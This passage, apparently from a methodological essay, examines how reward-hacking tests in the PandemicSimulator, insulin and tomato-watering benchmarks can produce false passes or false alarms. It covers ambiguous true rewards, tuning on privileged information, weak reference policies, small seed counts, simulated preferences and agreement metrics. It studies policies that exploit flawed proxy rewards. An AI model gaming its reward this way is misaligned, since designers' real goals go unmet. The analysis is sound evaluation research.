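| Locked down, few ill | No | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Open, many ill | No | 2.5 | 1.25 |

A replay cannot distinguish the models, because they give the same results for everything that happened. Their predictions differ for lockdowns imposed while few people are ill, which is when the early-restricting policy imposes them. Its restrictions hold infections steady in model A, but in model B infections still double about every eight days, so the policy does political damage for little benefit. The proxy might not favour such a policy at all.

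The English replay has a similar ambiguity. The model uses a single transmission rate for each of its four levels of restrictions throughout the replay, but the more infectious Alpha variant spread through England during that winter. The estimated rates for the restrictions in force at the time may therefore include some of the variant's effect. Iannucci and colleagues find that their controllers reduce the load on intensive care, broadly by acting slightly earlier and relaxing strict measures somewhat earlier than the government did. The same model simulated the outcomes of these untried actions, so the improvement is no more certain than those simulations.

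In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023) trained simpler models to imitate an agent-based epidemic simulator, much as a simulator imitates a real epidemic. Models trained only on runs without interventions could mispredict the effects of interventions and lead to worse policy choices, while the predictions of models also trained on runs with interventions stayed close to the simulator's.

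They measure a model's error as an average over interventions:

$$\text{error}=\mathbb{E}_{\iota\sim\eta}\left[d\!\left(P_\iota,\hat P_\iota\right)\right]$$

Here P_ι is the distribution of outcomes in the simulator under intervention ι, P̂_ι is the simpler model's prediction, d is the difference between them, and η is the weight given to each intervention. An average suits a policymaker who already knows which interventions are likely, but it gives less protection against a trained policy, because training searches for the highest score. If a model is accurate for 99 schedules of restrictions and badly underestimates infections under the hundredth, its average error is small, but training is likely to find the hundredth. The largest error across all schedules would be a safer measure.

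Replay is more informative if it covers places that acted differently. An experimenter could fit the model to data from cities that locked down late and test it on one that locked down early. If no city has done what the policy does, the claim that the policy would work in practice is still a guess.

### Testing in a second simulator

A policy that depends on the quirks of one simulator should do worse in another. Wan and colleagues planned with a model that has no exposed state and then generated the epidemic from one that does. They report that their method still outperformed the fixed policies. The result is encouraging, but their planner kept re-estimating its model from new data, which a network cannot do once its training has ended.

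*Reduced modelling and optimal control of epidemiological individual-based models with contact heterogeneity* (2022) learns its controls with a reduced model that takes little compute, then runs them 50 times in the detailed individual-based model that the reduced one approximates. It also compares the reduced model before and after retraining. Retraining on runs of the learned control can supply evidence that historical data lack about the actions the policy prefers, but that evidence still comes from a simulator.

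*EpiWorld* warns that reinforcement-learning policies trained in simulated epidemics transfer poorly to other diseases or periods. Results from traffic and electricity control suggest, though only by analogy, how much performance a policy might lose. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) moved controllers from fast simulators to more detailed ones. A simple feedback rule lost 4.31% of its performance, and a program that replans from current measurements lost 6.94%. Every trained or prompted controller except the paper's own lost more.

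The pandemic test needs to allow for this, because its reference policy imitates fairly simple schedules and may transfer better than a policy trained for a high score. The proxy-trained policy could then fall below the reference in a second simulator for reasons unrelated to its reward. Running the policy trained on the true reward there as well helps separate the explanations. In the original simulator, the proxy-trained policy did worse than the reference and the policy trained on the true reward did better. The second simulator could give any of these results:

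| Proxy-trained policy, compared with the reference | True-reward policy, compared with the reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Better | The proxy is at fault in both simulators |
| Worse | Worse | Both trained policies may depend on details of the original simulator |
| Better | Better | The reward-hacking verdict depended on the original simulator |

A second simulator is a useful check only if it differs from the first on the assumption in doubt. Two simulators whose residents never react to risk can produce the same result and both be wrong. PandemicSimulator and EpidemiOptim also give a policy different observations and actions, so a policy trained in one cannot run in the other without a translation that could cause errors. It would be easier to change PandemicSimulator, for instance by making residents skip shops and parties as cases rise, and run the same trained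 policies in the modified version.

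## Validation errors that produce false passes and false alarms

Even with a perfect simulator, the test can give the wrong result, because experimenters still choose the true reward, the training settings, the reference policy and the number of runs. A false pass means accepting a policy, or a method for preventing reward hacking, that would fail to meet the designers' goals in use, while a false alarm means rejecting one that would have met them. Seven experimental design errors can cause these results, and research on the pandemic task and its companion tasks illustrates all of them.

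### Treating the stipulated reward as the intent

In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues train on health risk and score on the cost of treatment, while Laidlaw and colleagues and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* do the reverse. Pan and colleagues' summary of the nine proxies is also inconsistent. It gives the task's objective as minimising health risk, but describes the proxy's flaw as using risk in place of cost.

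As a result, the policy that one team counts as a failure is roughly the one that another team uses as its upper bound. With invented penalties, where lower is better:

| Policy | Health risk | Cost | Verdict if health is the true reward | Verdict if cost is the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 6 | 6 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Trained on health risk | 2 | 9 | Upper bound | Reward hacking |
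| Trained on cost | 20 | 3 | Reward hacking | Upper bound |

The error can bias a test in either direction. In the pandemic task, setting the political penalty higher than the public's real resentment warrants produces a false alarm about early restrictions, and setting it too low produces a false pass.

A good reply to this objection is that the methods under test never receive the true reward function. If the resulting policy scores well on the true reward, the method has recovered part of an objective it was not given, which is informative whether that objective is health or cost.

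The reply supports conclusions about methods but not about policies. It cannot show that an early lockdown is misaligned or that a cheap insulin plan is wrong for a particular patient. Reversing the rewards may also change how hard the task is. The repair method was designed for proxies that overestimate reward, and the cost proxy in the insulin task is different because it penalises treatment that keeps the patient healthy. Success with one version of the task therefore doesn't guarantee success with the other.

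Experimenters can reduce the problem by scoring the finished policies on several defensible true rewards, which requires no further training if they have recorded each component separately. They should also report the weight at which the conclusion changes. For the invented early and late policies, it changed at a political weight of 4/7, so a reader who would give political cost less weight should reject the conclusion that reward hacking occurred.

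### Tuning with information a deployer would lack

Laidlaw and colleagues tried each penalty at 7 or 14 strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. A government that knew only the proxy could not choose this way. Their full results show how much the choice matters in the pandemic task, where the reference policy scores −12.26. The third column averages the median true returns across all the strengths tried, which is what a designer would get on average by picking a strength at random.

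| Penalty | Best strength | Average over all strengths | Strengths that beat the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, chi-squared | −12.29 | −19.62 | 0 of 7 |
| Actions, KL | −12.20 | −17.41 | 1 of 14 |
| States, chi-squared | −10.68 | −11.13 | 6 of 7 |
| States, KL | −10.24 | −24.66 | 7 of 14 |
| States and actions, chi-squared | −11.17 | −14.10 | 5 of 7 |
| States and actions, KL | −11.73 | −19.28 | 7 of 14 |

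The KL penalty on states has both the best score and the worst average in the table. The averages depend on which penalty strengths the team tried, and it tried a wider range for KL because the theory gives less guidance on how strong that penalty should be. The averages are therefore not a fair comparison of the two divergences.

Laidlaw and colleagues published the results at every strength, and they argue that occupancy penalties and chi-squared penalties work well over a wider range than the alternatives. This holds for the chi-squared penalty on states, where picking a strength at random would lower the return by only 0.45 points on average, compared with 14.4 for the KL penalty on states.

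The best of several noisy results also owes part of its score to chance. The seven strongest KL penalties on states have an average score of −10.67. If they were all equally good and returns from different seeds typically varied by about 0.5, the best of the seven medians would be about −10.3 by chance alone. The reported −10.24 is therefore no evidence that one of these penalty strengths is better than the others.

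*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* used the true reward to select penalties for the three baselines that have one, but not for its own method. Giving this unavoidable advantage to the baselines was sensible because it biases the comparison against the paper's own conclusion.

However, the paper's statement that its method never uses privileged information is hard to reconcile with how the team chose learning rates and network sizes for the learned rewards. They compared runs of the reference policy with runs of policies trained on the proxy and on the true reward. A designer who had a policy trained on the true reward would not need to repair the proxy. The team chose settings for the preference-learning baselines in the same way, so the comparison may still be fair, but all of these methods could do worse in a real application.

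Tuning with the true reward causes false passes. Experimenters can avoid them by fixing a rule for choosing settings before looking at any true returns, or by tuning on one task and testing on another. If a method needs a few true-reward evaluations, experimenters should count them among the resources it uses.

### Beating a weak reference policy

A very poor reference policy can produce a false pass, because almost any policy beats it. The policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on the pandemic proxy has a true return of −29.57, which gives it a normalised score of −1.8 against a reference policy that scored −12.26. If the reference policy had scored −40, the same trained policy would have a normalised score of about +0.28 and would no longer count as reward hacking.

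Some reference policies in these benchmarks are weak by design. In the tomato-watering task, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a reference policy on the true reward, then made it act at random 10% of the time to leave room for improvement. The repair paper's reference for that task learned in a garden with only a few of the tomatoes, and its insulin reference imitates only a handful of demonstrations.

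Reward repair works even with a randomly initialised reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* explains that the reference needs to visit different situations from the proxy-trained policy but does not need to perform well. However, a weak reference makes the paper's theoretical guarantee much less useful. Under idealised assumptions, the guarantee is that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it performs at least as well as the reference. If the reference is random, a very bad lockdown policy could meet that standard.

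Experimenters should therefore choose the policy that helps with training separately from the policy that sets the pass mark. For the pass mark, they could use the best simple rule they can find, such as raising the stage when half the hospital beds are full and lowering it when a quarter are. They should also report how far the pass-mark policy falls short of the policy trained on the true reward.

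A reference policy that is close to the best achievable one can cause false alarms, because the test will count a small shortfall from unfinished training as reward hacking.

### Few seeds, few policies and one person's labels

Laidlaw and colleagues report medians over five seeds, so two of the five training runs could be disastrous without affecting the median. At the second-weakest chi-squared penalty on states, the median was −11.25, which is better than the reference, but the standard deviation was 10.08. No term in the true reward can be positive, so no return can be above zero. With that median, a standard deviation this large requires at least one return far below the reference. Four returns near −11 and one near −34 would fit, and −34 is worse than the typical result with no penalty. In the table above, this penalty strength is one of the six counted as beating the reference.

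*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* first used three seeds and later added six more. With nine seeds, the repair method scored at least as high as every rival in all four tasks from the second round of preferences onwards. This is much better evidence than three seeds provided, but the extra runs in the pandemic task covered fewer rounds to save computation, so the comparison at the end of training in that task still depends on three seeds. The extra runs also left out state-constrained PPO, the method of Laidlaw and colleagues.

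The paper summarises the nine seeds with an interquartile mean, which drops the two best and the two worst and averages the other five. The measure was chosen because the results in several tasks have extreme values or fall into two groups. It is reasonable for estimating typical performance, but in a safety test the worst runs may be the most important result. If seven seeds have a normalised score of 0.9 and two have −5, the interquartile mean is 0.9 and the ordinary mean is −0.41.

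If one training run in ten leads to reward hacking, an experimenter needs 29 training runs with different seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Extra rollouts of the same trained policy cannot replace these runs.

In Polynomaly, one author labelled the 13 pandemic policies and left out ambiguous ones, which makes any detector look better than it would be in use. A second person could label the policies independently, or the team could fix a cut-off on the true return before running any detector. Ambiguous policies should stay in the collection as a separate group so readers can see how the detectors score them.

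Small samples mostly cause false passes, because rare failures do not appear in them. They can also cause false alarms when one unusually bad run lowers an average over three seeds.

### Simulated preferences

The preferences in the repair paper came from a program that compared true returns, not from people. According to the paper, this is standard practice, and collecting so many judgments from experts would be too expensive.

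In the pandemic task, this simulated judge may rarely make mistakes at first. Laidlaw and colleagues' proxy-trained policy and reference policy differ by about 17 points of true return. If the returns being compared differ by even half that much, the formula given earlier for inconsistent answers implies an error rate below 1 in 5,000. A person comparing two six-month epidemics is unlikely to be so reliable.

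*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests the effect of noisier answers, but only in the tomato-watering task. It divides every difference in return by a temperature T before applying that formula, so a higher T means more mistakes. Raising T from 1 to 1.1 had no effect on performance, but raising it to 2 made performance worse. The smaller increase is a very mild test, because a pair that the judge labels correctly 90% of the time at T = 1 is still labelled correctly about 88% of the time at T = 1.1, compared with 75% at T = 2. The experiment doesn't show how noisy answers would affect the method in the pandemic task, where the runs are longer and the reward is more complicated.

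Random mistakes are also easier to correct than systematic ones. If five people each judge a pair correctly 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Suppose instead that officials give political cost half the weight it has in the true reward. By the same formula with T = 1, they would prefer the invented early restriction policy about 62% of the time, although the true reward ranks it lower. Collecting more answers would then make a majority vote more likely to give the wrong ranking.

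People may also judge behaviour by something other than total reward. The paper cites research by Knox and colleagues in which human preferences between short segments of behaviour fitted *regret*, a measure of how far each decision fell short of the best one available, better than total reward. A town that makes good decisions but suffers an unlucky outbreak can have low total reward and low regret, so a person might prefer its run while the simulated judge rejects it.

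The paper's experiments use the returns of complete runs in the realistic tasks, where regret could not be calculated. According to the paper, the competing models of human preference agree for complete runs that begin and end in the same state, if the environment has no randomness. PandemicSimulator is random, and two runs can end with very different numbers of infected people, so the models may disagree there. The paper's guarantee about matching the reference policy assumes noiseless preferences based on regret, but the experiments use noisy preferences based on return, so they do not test the guarantee under its assumptions.

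Preferences generated from the true reward are likely to produce false passes for methods that learn from preferences. A few hundred comparisons by real officials would show how often people agree with that reward. Without such comparisons, experimenters can repeat the noise test in the pandemic task and add judges with systematic biases, such as one who ignores political consequences or remembers only the last month.

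### Scoring agreement with past decisions

*EpiWorld*, which uses a language model to propose restrictions, compares policies' choices with what governments actually did. On its COVID-19 task, agreement with past decisions ranged only from 90.1% to 98.9%, while the reduction in hospitalisations ranged from 8.2% to 22.0%. Because agreement was high throughout, it was little help in identifying which policies worked much better. The paper describes agreement as a plausibility check, not a measure of quality.

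The agreement may be high partly because EpiWorld restricts what the language model can propose. Fixed rules taken from public-health protocols exclude some measures, including restrictions out of proportion to the situation. Governments that followed similar protocols would have made many of the same choices.

Agreement is also easy to achieve when most decisions are to change nothing. Suppose a government keeps the same stage for 192 days, except for four consecutive days on which it moves from stage 0 to stage 4. Two policies could have made those daily decisions instead:

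| Policy | Days that differ from the government's decisions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Never restricts | 4 | 97.9% |
| Makes the same four moves two weeks earlier | 8 | 95.8% |

In the 1,000-person town, infections grow about fivefold in two weeks. The early policy would therefore begin restrictions with about a fifth as many infections as the government did, while the inactive policy would let the epidemic spread without restrictions. Yet the inactive policy has the higher agreement score.

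This measure gives false passes to policies that copy bad decisions or do nothing, and false alarms to policies that improve on the past. If experimenters use it, they should also report the score of a policy that never changes stage. It would be more useful to list the days on which the policy and the government differed and ask public-health officials to judge those decisions. EpiWorld's hospitalisation figures are a more direct measure of quality, but they come from a learned model of the epidemic, so they reflect that model's errors.

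### Reusing one simulator and one flaw

At least three later papers on preventing reward hacking use Pan and colleagues' proxy that omits political cost, and some of them also share code. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* builds largely on the code of Laidlaw and colleagues, including their policy network and most of their training settings. A mistake in the shared code could affect the results in both papers.

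Reusing a benchmark makes results easier to compare, but it also lets researchers design methods around a flaw they already know. For example, the repair method works best on proxies that give too much reward, as the pandemic proxy does. This does not show that the team fitted its method to the benchmark, since the paper argues that most known cases of reward hacking involve overly generous rewards. Similarly, a researcher who knows this benchmark is unlikely to forget political cost when listing features for the linear version of worst-case training, but a designer facing a new problem might forget a feature that matters as much.

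The repair paper partly addresses this concern by testing a second pandemic proxy, identical to the true reward except that the penalty for critical cases is 20 times smaller. The method still repaired the reward and needed fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. This proxy resembles the one that underweighted health in Pan and colleagues' experiments and did no visible harm, although they may have reduced the weight by a different amount.

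The same paper reports that its method did not reach near-optimal performance in the tomato-watering task when it started from a random network instead of a hand-written proxy. In the insulin task, policies trained on the repaired reward eventually got worse when training continued far beyond the length used during the repair, which tests at only the original length would have missed.

The benchmark also cannot measure how common reward hacking is, because researchers selected it for that failure and tuned the training partly to produce it. This is reasonable for testing a remedy, which requires a failure to prevent. But four of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues wrote did not lower the true reward, so a reader who saw only the later pandemic results could easily overestimate the risk.

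Adding seeds or papers does not solve the problem, because they still test the same flaw. In a better design, one team would write ten proxies, some flawed and some sound, and give them to a second team without saying which are flawed. The second team would apply its method to all ten, and the first would score the results. The sound proxies are important because a remedy can also do harm. A strong penalty for departing from the reference policy would hold back a policy even if its reward was correct, and a benchmark with only flawed proxies could not detect that harm.

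### A checklist for reading or running the test

- Check that the proxy-trained policy earned a high proxy return. If it did not, its low true return may come from poor training.
- Ask who chose the true reward, and look for another defensible version that would change the verdict.
- Find out how the team chose every setting. If it used the true reward, look at the results for all the settings and not only the best.
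- Compare the reference policy with a good simple rule and with a policy trained on the true reward.
- Look for the score of every seed, especially the worst. Be cautious if there is only a median or a trimmed average.
- If the method learns from preferences, check whether they came from people. If they did not, look for tests with both random and systematic mistakes on the same task.
- Compare any score for agreement with past decisions with the score of a policy that never changes anything.
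- Check whether the method has faced a flaw that its designers did not know about, and a proxy with no flaw.
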